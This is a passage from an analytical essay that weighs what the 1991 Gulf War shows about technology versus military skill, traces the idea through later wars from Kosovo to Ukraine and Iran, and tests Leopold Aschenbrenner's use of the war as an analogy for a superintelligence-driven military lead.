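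Biddle concluded that the United States should not cut training to pay for new weapons. In his words, "A less-skilled military is more dangerous than less-advanced technology." The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) repeats this argument and contrasts it with the lessons in a Chinese military encyclopaedia, which include control of the electromagnetic spectrum and deep air attacks but not superior training. Chinese military writers do, however, mention the need for better personnel.

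Some American analysts had suggested cutting training for a while to buy new weapons, then restoring skills when a threat appeared. Biddle doubted this would work, because nobody understood well how armies become skilled, and rebuilding a competent force might take longer than building its equipment.

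## Forecasts drawn from the war and the wars that tested them

Biddle advised protecting training, but many American officials in the 1990s based their plans on the revolution in military affairs. Rivals looked for ways to defeat a force built around sensors and precision weapons. Several later wars tested the forecasts under conditions different from those of 1991.

### What American planners expected

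William Perry had run weapons development at the Pentagon in the late 1970s and later became secretary of defense. In *Desert Storm and Deterrence* (1991), he wrote that a new class of systems had given American forces "a revolutionary advance in military capability". According to *The Mystique of U.S. Air Power* (2020), Richard Cheney, the defense secretary during the war, also spoke of a revolution in warfare.

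The systems dated from Perry's first period at the Pentagon, when the Soviet Union and its allies had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured troop carriers as the United States. The United States hoped to offset this with precision weapons, stealth aircraft to deliver them and sensors to find targets. In a speech printed as *Perry on Precision Strike* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1997), Perry said that the Coalition had used the same technology against "essentially equal numbers" of Iraqis in 1991 and had won quickly with few casualties. But the Coalition had about 2.5 ground troops for each Iraqi, so Perry attributed to technology some of what the larger force achieved through numbers.

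American bombing had become much more accurate by 1991. *Air Power Promises and Modernization Trends after Operation Desert Storm* (Bloomgarden and Conetta, 1994) compares what American crews needed to hit a target of 6,000 square feet with 2,000-pound bombs. In the Second World War it took 9,000 bombs and 1,500 flights, and in Vietnam 176 bombs and 44 flights. In 1991 it took 30 unguided bombs and eight flights, or a single laser-guided bomb. The last figure is a best case, since GAO found that crews dropped four guided bombs on an average target, but even four is far fewer than 9,000.

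Bloomgarden and Conetta doubted that accuracy alone would change what governments could achieve by force. They found three separate promises in the claims for air power:

- Aircraft could raid chosen sites, such as nuclear plants, by surprise and at little risk.
- A bombing campaign against a whole country could defeat it without a costly ground war.
- Aircraft could dominate an enemy army so completely that ground troops would not have to fight it.

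Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, was more careful than Perry. His 1992 assessment, later published as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), says that a revolution needs new technology, weapons systems, ways of operating and organisations, and that an army's effectiveness can grow tenfold or more when all four combine.

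Krepinevich thought that 1991 offered only a glimpse of a military revolution. He compared it to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where nearly 500 British tanks broke the German line within hours but their commanders had no plan to exploit the gap. In *Cavalry to Computer* (1994), he counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century and did not think the Gulf War qualified as another. American forces had used no dramatically new doctrine or organisations in 1991, and had dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as over Southeast Asia in 1972. He also warned in *The National Interest* that monopolies on new methods of war do not last, and that cheap information technology would make this one easier to break.

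Bloomgarden and Conetta quote Eliot Cohen, who directed the Gulf War Air Power Survey, as saying that it was "probably too soon" to declare without reservation that a new era of warfare had begun, and that "if a revolution is to occur, someone must make it."

In *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems*, Admiral William Owens (1996), the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, proposed quickly linking sensors, command networks and precision weapons so closely that American forces would always act faster than their opponents could. He thought the United States could have this system decades before any other country, and that it would allow a smaller force. To critics who said it would work only against an inept enemy in open desert, he replied that better sensors would also help in cities and jungles. That is true, but it is weaker than his original claim, because sensors can help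 a little in a city without making losses there as low as they were in the desert.

These ideas shaped American plans. According to Bloomgarden and Conetta, the Pentagon relied heavily on air power when it planned to fight two regional wars at once with a force a third smaller than in 1990. Malkasian writes that Donald Rumsfeld's defence review of 2001 adopted the revolution in military affairs as policy, and that a large exercise in 2002, Millennium Challenge, was meant to prove it. The exercise instead became famous because Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the opposing side, sank 16 American warships in the simulation with missiles and small boats. He had sent orders by motorcycle courier to leave no radio messages to intercept. The organisers refloated the ships so that the exercise could go on.

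Some officers had warned against reading so much into one war. Lohide (1994), in *Desert Storm's Siren Song*, pointed to Israel, whose commanders built their doctrine and purchases around fast tank attacks supported by aircraft after their victory in 1967. When Egypt attacked in 1973, its infantry had trained hard with antitank weapons and was protected by anti-aircraft missiles, and Israeli losses were far heavier than in 1967. The historian Lawrence Freedman (1993), in *Lessons of the Gulf War*, also advised extreme caution, since every war has its own combination of unique features.

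### Lessons in Moscow and Beijing

Soviet officers predicted much of this before the Americans did. From the late 1970s they wrote about a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network of sensors and long-range weapons that could find and hit targets across a whole country. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, was its best-known advocate. Luttwak thinks Owens merely gave Ogarkov's idea a new name.

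The Gulf War therefore confirmed a Soviet theory through the defeat of Soviet weapons. *Desert Storm and Its Meaning* (Lambeth, 1992), a RAND study of Russian commentary, calls the contest between Coalition aircraft and Iraqi air defences close to a laboratory test of the American and Soviet ways of war. Russian analysts concluded that air power could now make victory possible with few losses, that dense, overlapping air defences were vulnerable, and that tanks could not survive long when the enemy controlled the air. They also thought that Russian forces needed better training and motivation to make full use of their equipment. Russia could act on little of this at the time, because the Soviet state was collapsing and its arms industry had run out of money.

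China had more money and more time. Its army was large but poorly equipped, and it had trained for a long war on Chinese territory, so the Iraqi defeat alarmed China's leaders. In 1993 Jiang Zemin approved new military guidelines centered on winning local wars "under high-technology conditions". Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, describes the new guidelines in *Active Defense* (2019) as one of the few major changes in Chinese strategy since 1949.

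China then built weapons that could deny an attacker the advantages the Coalition had enjoyed. It deployed large numbers of ballistic missiles that can reach airfields and ports in the western Pacific, including the DF-21D, which it designed to hit a moving aircraft carrier about 1,500 kilometres away. It bought long-range anti-aircraft missiles and then built its own, and it fielded a stealth fighter and its own navigation satellites. Malkasian reports that analysts generally consider the Russian and Chinese systems effective enough to defeat an air campaign like that of 1991.

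Chinese officers considered skill too, although more of the money went to equipment. Since 2015 official newspapers have criticised commanders who cannot judge a situation, make a decision or deal with the unexpected. At the Zhurihe training base in Inner Mongolia, a resident force imitates a Western army, much as the American one in California imitated a Soviet army. In a 2014 series of seven mock battles, it beat the visiting brigades six times. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how much the training has helped.

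The strategist Richard Lacquement writes in *The Gulf War 30 Years Later* (2020) that some governments learned from the war never to fight the United States without nuclear weapons. He notes that India, Pakistan and North Korea all joined the nuclear club after 1991. His explanation fits North Korea better than the other two. The war was probably a minor cause for India and Pakistan, since India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and both were arming mainly against each other.

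### Kosovo: an army that hid

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking and expelling Kosovo's ethnic Albanians. NATO's advantage in the air was as great as the Coalition's in 1991, and it had better weapons, including satellite-guided bombs that could be used through cloud. But the Yugoslav army had studied the Gulf War, and NATO had ruled out a ground attack.

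Yugoslav units dispersed and hid their vehicles in woods, barns and villages. They built dummy tanks from wood and plastic sheeting, and dummy guns from logs and old wheels. NATO pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, as Coalition pilots had stayed above 12,000 in the Gulf War.

After 78 days and about 10,500 strike flights, the two sides gave very different accounts of the damage. The last column of the table shows what a US Air Force team found when it searched the ground afterwards, according to a May 2000 *Newsweek* report.

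| Yugoslav equipment in Kosovo | NATO's claim, June 1999 | NATO's revised claim, September 1999 | Wrecks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured troop carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

The Yugoslavs had time to remove some wrecks, so their true losses were probably higher than the figures in the last column. NATO estimated that there were about 350 tanks in Kosovo. Even its revised claim would mean that the bombing destroyed 27 per cent of them, compared with 48 per cent of Iraqi tanks in 1991. The wrecks found amount to only 4 per cent of the tanks in Kosovo.

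The air defence crews hid as well. They switched on their radars rarely and briefly, and moved often. On 27 March a battery with SA-3 missiles, a design of the early 1960s, shot down an F-117, the only stealth aircraft ever lost to enemy fire. The crew was helped by its long-wave radar and by the similar routes the F-117s had been flying on successive nights. But NATO lost only two piloted aircraft to enemy fire in about 38,000 flights, or 0.05 per 1,000, about a seventh of the Coalition's rate in 1991. By hiding, the Yugoslav crews survived and forced NATO to keep up its patrols, but they could not stop the bombing.

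President Slobodan Milošević's acceptance of NATO's terms on 3 June 1999 is the best evidence for the prediction that bombing could defeat a country without a ground war. By then NATO was bombing bridges, factories and the electricity grid in Serbia, but Russia had also withdrawn its support for him, and NATO governments had begun to discuss an invasion. The campaign failed in its first aim of protecting Kosovo's Albanians, because Yugoslav forces drove out about 850,000 of them during the bombing. Expelling civilians takes few heavy weapons, and soldiers in small groups are hard to bomb.

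The Yugoslav army could hide in Kosovo because nobody forced it to gather its forces. An army that has to hold a line against tanks must gather its vehicles and guns near that line, where aircraft can find them. Kosovo therefore supports Biddle's claim that cover and concealment can reduce the effect of a large lead in technology, but it also shows why the Coalition's aircraft and ground troops were more effective together in 1991 than either would have been alone.

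### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was the closest to a repeat of 1991. The enemy and much of its equipment were the same, but the United States and Britain attacked with about 145,000 ground troops instead of 540,000. They started the ground war within a day or so of the main bombing, and they had to fight in towns as well as desert. Baghdad fell after three weeks.

About 140 Americans died before President George W. Bush declared major combat over on 1 May 2003. Malkasian puts this at one death for every 2,500 military personnel, a rate about 50 percent higher than his figure of one in 3,700 for 1991.

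The change in numbers alone should have raised the loss rate far more. Iraq had about 400,000 soldiers on paper, so the attackers, who had outnumbered the defenders 2.5 to 1 in 1991, were outnumbered nearly three to one this time. The square-law model used earlier implies a roughly fiftyfold rise in the loss rate. That calculation overstates Iraqi strength, since many soldiers again went home without fighting, but it still makes it unlikely that the Coalition's numbers were the main cause of its low losses in 1991. The five weeks of preliminary bombing were not essential either, at least against Iraq.

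The 2003 Iraq war is less useful for separating the effects of technology and skill, because the gap between the two sides had grown in both. About 68 per cent of the bombs and missiles were precision-guided, compared with 8 per cent in 1991, and Iraq had spent 12 years under sanctions. A US Army War College team led by Biddle studied the campaign, interviewed participants on both sides, and found that Iraqi forces made the same kinds of mistake as in 1991. The Republican Guard deployed mostly outside Baghdad instead of preparing the city's buildings for defence, Iraqi troops failed to destroy important bridges, and militiamen charged tanks in pickup trucks.

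The easy victory in 1991 encouraged the belief that a small force would be enough to invade Iraq in 2003. That force was too small to control the country afterwards, and nearly 4,500 American troops had died in Iraq by the end of 2011. In *The Revolution in Strategic Affairs* (1998), Lawrence Freedman had warned that weaker opponents would avoid decisive battles and try to inflict pain and gain time.

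#### Two opponents who hid better

Both sides of the argument also cite the war in Afghanistan. In late 2001 small American teams with radios and lasers directed bombs onto Taliban positions while local allies attacked. The Taliban collapsed within weeks, and Malkasian notes that some analysts took this "Afghan model" as confirmation of the revolution. Biddle's *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (2002) found that the model had worked quickly against troops on exposed ridges and much less well against al-Qaeda fighters who had learned to hide. Ahead of Operation Anaconda in March 2002, American aircraft and satellites concentrated on a single valley but found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions there before American infantry ran into them.

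In 2006 Israel fought Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia with good antitank missiles, for 34 days. Israel had complete control of the air and far better equipment, but Hezbollah's fighters used prepared, hidden positions and many of them held their ground. Israel lost about 120 soldiers. Biddle and Jeffrey Friedman (2008) calculated that Hezbollah inflicted more Israeli casualties per fighter than any of the Arab armies Israel fought between 1956 and 1982. Israel committed its troops late and hesitantly, which may have helped Hezbollah. Even so, the war is one of the few real cases in which an attacker with a large technological advantage faced a fairly skilled defender, and the attacker's loss rate was much higher than in 1991.

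### Ukraine: precision weapons on both sides

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both sides have had satellites or access to satellite images, guided missiles and, increasingly, drones. Neither has won control of the air over the front, mainly because both have many anti-aircraft missiles. The war therefore provides little evidence about the effects of a technology gap, but a good deal about what happens when both armies have modern weapons.

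The results have varied greatly with the strength of the defence. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops attacked a thinly held part of the Russian line near Kharkiv and advanced up to 70 kilometres in about a week. In June 2023 they attacked in the south with new Western tanks and armoured vehicles, but Russia had spent months building trenches, deep minefields and several lines of defence there, with reserves behind them. According to Ukraine's commander, General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, its troops advanced 17 kilometres in five months.

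Russia also had more attack drones and helicopters in 2023, so the strength of the defence may not fully explain the difference. But in August 2024, when both sides had far more drones than in 2023, Ukrainian troops crossed a weakly defended border into Russia's Kursk region and took about 1,000 square kilometres within two weeks. The Ukrainians had surprised the defenders and jammed many of their drones.

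Biddle argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* article, that his theory predicts such results. He added that the losses are not unusual by historical standards. Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their prewar tanks in the first year or so, but Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had at the start of that year, and did so again in 1944. On this evidence, new weapons have made the battlefield somewhat deadlier, and armies have adapted to them as they did to earlier ones.

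His article appeared before drones became the main killers at the front. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds (2025), of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Attacks have since become extremely slow and costly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties by the end of 2025 and that its offensive towards the town of Pokrovsk had advanced about 70 metres a day, slower than the Allied advance on the Somme in 1916.

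### Iran: control of the air without a ground army

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran with about 200 aircraft, while agents inside the country used small drones against air defences and missile launchers. Within days Israeli aircraft were flying freely over Tehran, more than 1,500 kilometres from Israel. In 12 days of fighting Israel lost no crewed aircraft and killed many of Iran's senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June seven American B-2 stealth bombers dropped 14 of the world's largest conventional bombs on two underground enrichment plants.

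This campaign fulfilled the promise of precise, low-risk raids at least as well as any other. In one respect it was also more impressive than the first week of the 1991 air war, because a single country of ten million people carried it out against much more distant targets.

Israel's hunt for Iranian missile launchers also went better than the Coalition's hunt in 1991, when Coalition aircraft had no confirmed kills of mobile launchers. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, which killed about 30 people, but its launches fell from well over 100 on the first night to a few dozen a day or fewer. Israel said it had destroyed or disabled about half of the launchers. That figure comes from the attacker, as the Coalition's false reports did, but Israel had drones that could watch an area for hours, and it published video of many of the strikes.

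The 2025 raids left the state of Iran's nuclear programme uncertain. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and afterwards the International Atomic Energy Agency could not verify where it was. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Planners had missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, and although they knew where Iran's main plants were in 2025, the uranium was easier to move than the plants.

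On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran had rebuilt part of its missile force in the eight months since the first war. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at the Gulf states that hosted American bases, and it effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. A ceasefire took effect in early April, after a bombing campaign about as long as the 38-day one that preceded the ground attack in 1991. By then Khamenei's son had succeeded him, and the government still controlled the country.

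Iraq's government also survived the bombing in 1991, and it took a ground attack to drive its army out of Kuwait. Nobody attacked Iran on the ground, so its forces had no line to hold and could keep launching from hidden sites. These wars show that an attacker with near-total control of the air can destroy almost any target it can find and still fail to force a government to give in. Iran's air defences were weak and its commanders were caught by surprise, however, so this result may not hold against a better-prepared country.

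### Statistical tests

Wars differ in many ways at once, so some researchers have compared large numbers of them. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle measured technology by the average age of the designs of each side's main weapons. He found that the side with the more modern weapons won only eight of 16 wars between 1956 and 1992.

The sample is too small to prove that technology is worthless. If the side with better weapons had a 60 per cent chance of winning each war, it would still win eight or fewer of 16 wars about 28 per cent of the time. If its chance were 80 per cent, that would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. Biddle's count is therefore good evidence against the view that better weapons usually decide wars, but not against a moderate advantage. Average weapon age is also a crude measure. It doesn't account for sensors or training, and most of the gaps in age were much smaller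 than the one in 1991.

Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz (2012), in *What Determines Military Victory?*, tested the other half of Biddle's theory. They examined how armies fought in a sample of conventional wars since the First World War and found that those using the modern system were more likely to win. Researchers have to judge an army's methods from histories written after the result was known, which may make winners look more skilled than they were.

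Other studies point to causes behind both skill and equipment:

- Michael Beckley (2010) found that economically developed countries fight better, and that this accounts for much of the effect other scholars had attributed to democracy or culture.
- Jason Lyall, in *Divided Armies* (2020), studied 250 wars since 1800. Armies that recruited from ethnic groups their governments had repressed suffered more desertion and heavier losses. Iraq's Shia and Kurdish conscripts fit this pattern closely.
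- Richard Saunders and Mark Souva (2020) found that the side with air superiority was much more likely to win. This favours technology, although an air force also needs highly trained people.

None of these studies tests the interaction effect at 73 Easting very well. A good test would require many wars in which an army with a very large lead in technology fought a skilled one, and such wars are rare. The studies also mostly explain who won, and few deal with the loss rate.

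### Whether an army can still hide

The best argument against applying Biddle's theory today is that concealment has become much harder since 1991. In his simulation, Iraqi tanks on sunken ramps escaped American thermal sights because the sights were at ground level. A drone with a thermal camera can detect a tank in the ramp from directly above. It can also wait for hours, costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and can guide an attack on a single soldier, a target that would not have justified a laser-guided bomb.

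A simple model shows why the depth of the area under observation matters. Suppose that soldiers walk towards the front across a zone of width d at speed v, and that drones or artillery hit each of them at an average rate of λ times an hour. The share S who arrive unhurt is:

S = e^(−λd/v)

At three kilometres an hour and a loss rate of 0.2 per hour, 82 per cent of soldiers would cross a zone three kilometres deep, but only 37 per cent would cross one 15 kilometres deep. By 2025, drones in Ukraine could routinely reach about 15 kilometres behind the front. An army that loses most of its men on the way forward cannot mass for an attack, however well its junior leaders judge the terrain.

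Good force employment can still reduce λ. If better concealment halves λ to 0.1, 61 per cent of the soldiers get across the deeper zone. Armies in Ukraine reduce it by moving in twos and threes, in fog or under netting, and by jamming the drones' radio links. Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending partly on the operators' skill. These methods resemble those armies adopted in 1918, as Biddle's theory would predict. But they work better for infantry than for tanks, and two or three men who reach an enemy trench can rarely achieve much there.

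Drones have therefore made exposure more dangerous for everyone, and they may have made it impossible to hide a large armoured force for long within their range. That would be a bigger change than anything in 1991. So far, drones have not made wars between well-equipped armies quick or kept losses low. In Ukraine, cheap surveillance has helped defenders more than attackers, whereas forecasters in the 1990s expected it to produce fast victories with few losses.

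## The Gulf War in arguments about superintelligence

The promise of quick victories with few losses has returned in writing about AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that AI would soon do the work of human researchers and then far surpass them. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will dominate everyone else militarily. The Gulf War is his main example of what a lead in technology can do in battle.

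His argument has four steps:

1. The Coalition crushed Iraq in 1991 because it had better technology, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and better tank sights.
2. Its lead was only 20 to 30 years, which was not "godlike or unfathomable".
3. Superintelligence would act as billions of automated scientists and engineers, and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be worth as much as the Coalition's lead over Iraq.
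4. Such a lead would probably let a country destroy even a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

Aschenbrenner writes that a country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, whereas superintelligence would improve every kind of weapon at once. The air war of 1991 fits this distinction, because the Coalition's broad lead in jammers, missiles and guided bombs mattered more than stealth alone.

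### Aschenbrenner's figures

Some of his figures for the war are accurate, but the most important ones are not.

| Aschenbrenner's figure | Better evidence |
|---|---|
| Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army | A common ranking in 1990, based on about a million men, of whom some 336,000 were in the Kuwait theatre in January 1991 |
| The Coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, or had fewer | About 2.5 Coalition ground troops for each Iraqi when the ground war began |
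| A 100-hour ground war | Correct, but it followed 38 days of bombing |
| 292 Coalition dead | About 240 in combat |
| 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead | 20,000 to 26,000 military dead (Conetta), or no more than a few thousand (Mueller) |
| Hundreds of thousands of Iraqis wounded or captured | About 87,000 captured, and an unknown number wounded |
| 31 Coalition tanks lost | About 15 in combat (Biddle) |
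| Over 3,000 Iraqi tanks destroyed | About 2,600 to 3,000 destroyed, captured or abandoned |
| A lead of 20 to 30 years | 27 years for Iraq's oldest common tanks, but 12 or fewer for the Republican Guard's T-72s |

His claim about the balance of forces is the most misleading. It matches the prewar American intelligence estimate, which was far too high. By the usual counts, the Coalition had a little over 3,000 tanks, while about 2,000 Iraqi tanks had survived the bombing. Iraq started with more artillery, but aircraft destroyed more than half of it.

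Aschenbrenner adds that attackers normally need three or five times the defenders' manpower. Officers use this rule of thumb for an attack on a single position, and the Coalition came close to that ratio across the whole theatre. His point does hold for some individual battles. The two sides were about equal at Medina Ridge, and the Americans had far fewer armoured vehicles than the Iraqis at Wadi al-Batin, yet the Americans won both battles with very few losses.

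The figure of 292 dead is probably the sum of 147 American combat deaths and 145 American deaths from accidents and other causes. It is often given as the Coalition total, although it leaves out the other countries' dead. The mistake hardly matters, since correcting it only changes the loss rate from one in 3,300 to one in 2,700. His figure of hundreds of thousands of Iraqis wounded or captured is much further off. Even a total of 200,000 would require more than 110,000 Iraqis to have been wounded but not captured, which is about half of all the men Iraq had left in the theatre by late February.

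The figure of 3,000 Iraqi tanks lost is roughly right. Iraq had between 3,475 and 3,850 tanks in the theatre, and CIA analysts later found that about 840 had escaped. But aircraft destroyed more than half of the lost tanks before the ground attack began, so comparing 3,000 with the Coalition's 31 lost tanks exaggerates how well Coalition tanks did against Iraqi ones.

#### The size of the lead

The figure of 20 to 30 years matters most to the argument, but it fits only part of the Iraqi army. It is fair for the regular army's T-55s and roughly right for many of Iraq's anti-aircraft missiles, but much too large for the Republican Guard's tanks, which fought the hardest battles. The Marines' low losses in older tanks also show that the age gap between two designs is a poor guide to losses.

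The Coalition's lead was also in the equipment its troops had in the field, since much of the underlying technology was decades old. Aschenbrenner compares this to a lead in research, which a country still has to turn into weapons.

#### Iran's missiles

Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, saying that Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles. About half of the 300 or so weapons were slow drones, and the 99 per cent was Israel's own figure. In October 2024 Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, and more than 30 landed on a single Israeli air base. The US Army's claims about the Patriot's success in 1991 also shrank once outsiders checked them, so early reports of interceptions are weak evidence for what superior technology can stop.

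### Whether a larger lead would need the enemy's mistakes

Aschenbrenner calls the Coalition's technology "utterly and completely decisive". The Coalition would very probably have won without its newest weapons, so this claim is most useful for explaining the Coalition's low losses. They probably required better technology, but they also depended on Iraqi mistakes.

A defender of the analogy could reply that a much larger technological lead would work even against an enemy that made no mistakes. The Gulf War cannot test this, but some colonial battles come closer. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army of about 25,000 with machine guns, artillery and gunboats killed more than 10,000 Sudanese soldiers, many of whom had only swords and spears. The British and Egyptian army lost 48 men, or about one in 520. That death rate is six times the Coalition's in 1991, although the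 Coalition's figure includes many more support troops.

The Sudanese had also made a disastrous mistake by charging across open ground in daylight. At Isandlwana in southern Africa in 1879, a Zulu army armed mostly with spears killed about 1,300 of some 1,800 British and allied troops, whose commander had divided his force and left the camp unfortified. Mistakes decided these battles even though the gap in weapons was wider than in 1991. The gap Aschenbrenner imagines would be even wider, so these cases weaken his claim without refuting it.

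### From months of lead to decades of weapons

AI developers are much closer together in technology than the Coalition and Iraq were. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of AI capability, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so researchers also compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep under their own control. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the gap between them had averaged four months since January, or eight points on its index. It compared those eight points to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so the gap in months depends a good deal on how it is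 measured.

The gap in cyberattack skills is similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber skills, and six months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months by October 2026, so it may have stopped shrinking.

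Other measures make the gap look smaller or larger. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The Index also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, which contradicts Epoch AI's finding that American models had always been ahead. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, however, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and estimated that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. None of these figures include unreleased models.

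The gap is therefore between a few weeks and a little over a year, and most estimates are between four and eight months. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on automated research turning such a lead into decades of military progress.

#### How fast research would have to be

Suppose that AI multiplies the speed of military research by m, so that each calendar year brings m years of ordinary progress. The leader gets this speed-up g years before the follower. In that time the leader makes mg years of progress while the follower makes g. After that both work at the same speed, and the leader stays ahead by:

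G = (m − 1) × g

If a century of progress takes less than a decade, as Aschenbrenner suggests, then m is at least 10. The table shows how many years of progress each lead equals when m is 10, and how fast research would have to be for each lead to equal 20 years.

| Lead in AI | Lead in weapons research at 10 times normal speed | Speed needed for a 20-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 years | 61 times normal |
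| 7 months | 5 years | 35 times normal |
| 14 months | 10.5 years | 18 times normal |
| 2 years | 18 years | 11 times normal |
| 3 years | 27 years | 8 times normal |

If technology advanced at ten times its normal speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress, roughly the lead that Aschenbrenner attributes to the Coalition. The leads that researchers measured in 2026 would be smaller than that. A four-month lead would equal about three years, which is about the gap between the M1A1 and the latest export T-72.

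Aschenbrenner answers that AI would improve itself faster and faster. If m keeps rising after both sides have the technology, G keeps growing too. He suggests that a lead of months could then be decisive, because it might separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI. The Gulf War can't rule this out. But if the follower takes the same path, it will make each of the leader's discoveries only a few months later.

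The leader would therefore have a few months to design a weapon, build it in large numbers, train people or machines to use it and win a war. The Coalition needed almost seven months to prepare its ground attack, even with weapons it already had. The F-117 entered service about five years after the decision to build it, and was first used in a large war eight years after that.

Robot factories might shorten these delays. Aschenbrenner expects them to produce billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, but his own evidence about China makes it uncertain whether they would favour the United States. He writes that China built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thinks it could outbuild the United States in AI data centres. If production mattered as much as he says, a country with more industry might overcome a rival's short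 lead in research.

#### A lead that needs no new weapons

Aschenbrenner also suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down an enemy's forces before the leader had built any new weapons. This is his best reason for thinking that a short lead would be enough. In April 2026, AISI reported some of the largest jumps in AI cyber ability it had seen, and it did not know whether open-weight models would catch up as quickly as they had before. But its simulated networks lacked the active defenders that a military network would have.

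Forces can work without networks, although usually less well. Iraq's air defence and Scud crews did so in 1991, using telephone lines. An army that expected a superhuman hacker would have reason to prepare such methods, but they would not fully replace the network.

### Nuclear-armed rivals

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy is weakest for Aschenbrenner's boldest claim, that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. He expects better sensors to find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. The war provides evidence only on the hunt for mobile launchers, in which the coalition had no confirmed kills. Even Israel's far more successful hunt in Iran in 2025 put only about half of the launchers out of action, by Israel's own count.

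Half would be nowhere near enough against nuclear missiles. If an attacker destroys each of n launchers with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance P of destroying them all is:

P = pⁿ

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each one. Missile defences could stop some of the missiles fired by the surviving launchers, but the attacker would be risking its cities on weapons it had never used in war.

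In a *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of a rival's submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at once, and the rival could respond with decoys, more weapons and better concealment. This is a strong argument that a lead of a few years in familiar kinds of technology would not end deterrence. It is weaker when applied to weapons that nobody has yet imagined. Aschenbrenner ultimately relies on such weapons, but he offers no evidence for them.

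A leader might also wrongly believe that their country could win. Global Security Review's *The AI Revolution's Outsized Impact on Deterrence* warns that AI may make governments confident of victory in situations that would otherwise be stable. The Gulf War gives some reason to worry, because coalition aircrews greatly overestimated how many mobile launchers they had destroyed, and American planners did not know about most of Iraq's nuclear sites. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but similar mistakes about a nuclear power could lead to a nuclear strike on the United States. *The AI guys meet national security*, a blog post written a week after Aschenbrenner's essay, says that his prediction of immunity from nuclear attack seems to make a first strike acceptable.

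A rival that expected to lose everything would also have a reason to act early. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang accept that superintelligence could give one state overwhelming power, but conclude that rivals would not let a state get that far. A state that saw a competitor approaching such a lead could disrupt the competitor's AI training with cyberattacks or, if those failed, bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Aschenbrenner sees the same incentive to strike early, and argues that the United States needs a large enough lead to make rivals accept a deal.

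Saddam Hussein let the Coalition build up its forces undisturbed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that a major power would not repeat this mistake. Their argument holds only if rivals recognise the danger in time, which is hard if the decisive progress happens quickly inside a few companies' computers.

### Whether a lead would last and be usable

Replies to Aschenbrenner have mostly been about his timeline and his politics. *The AI guys meet national security*, for example, does not discuss the Gulf War. But several writers disagree about whether the first country to build very advanced AI could keep its lead and turn it into military power.

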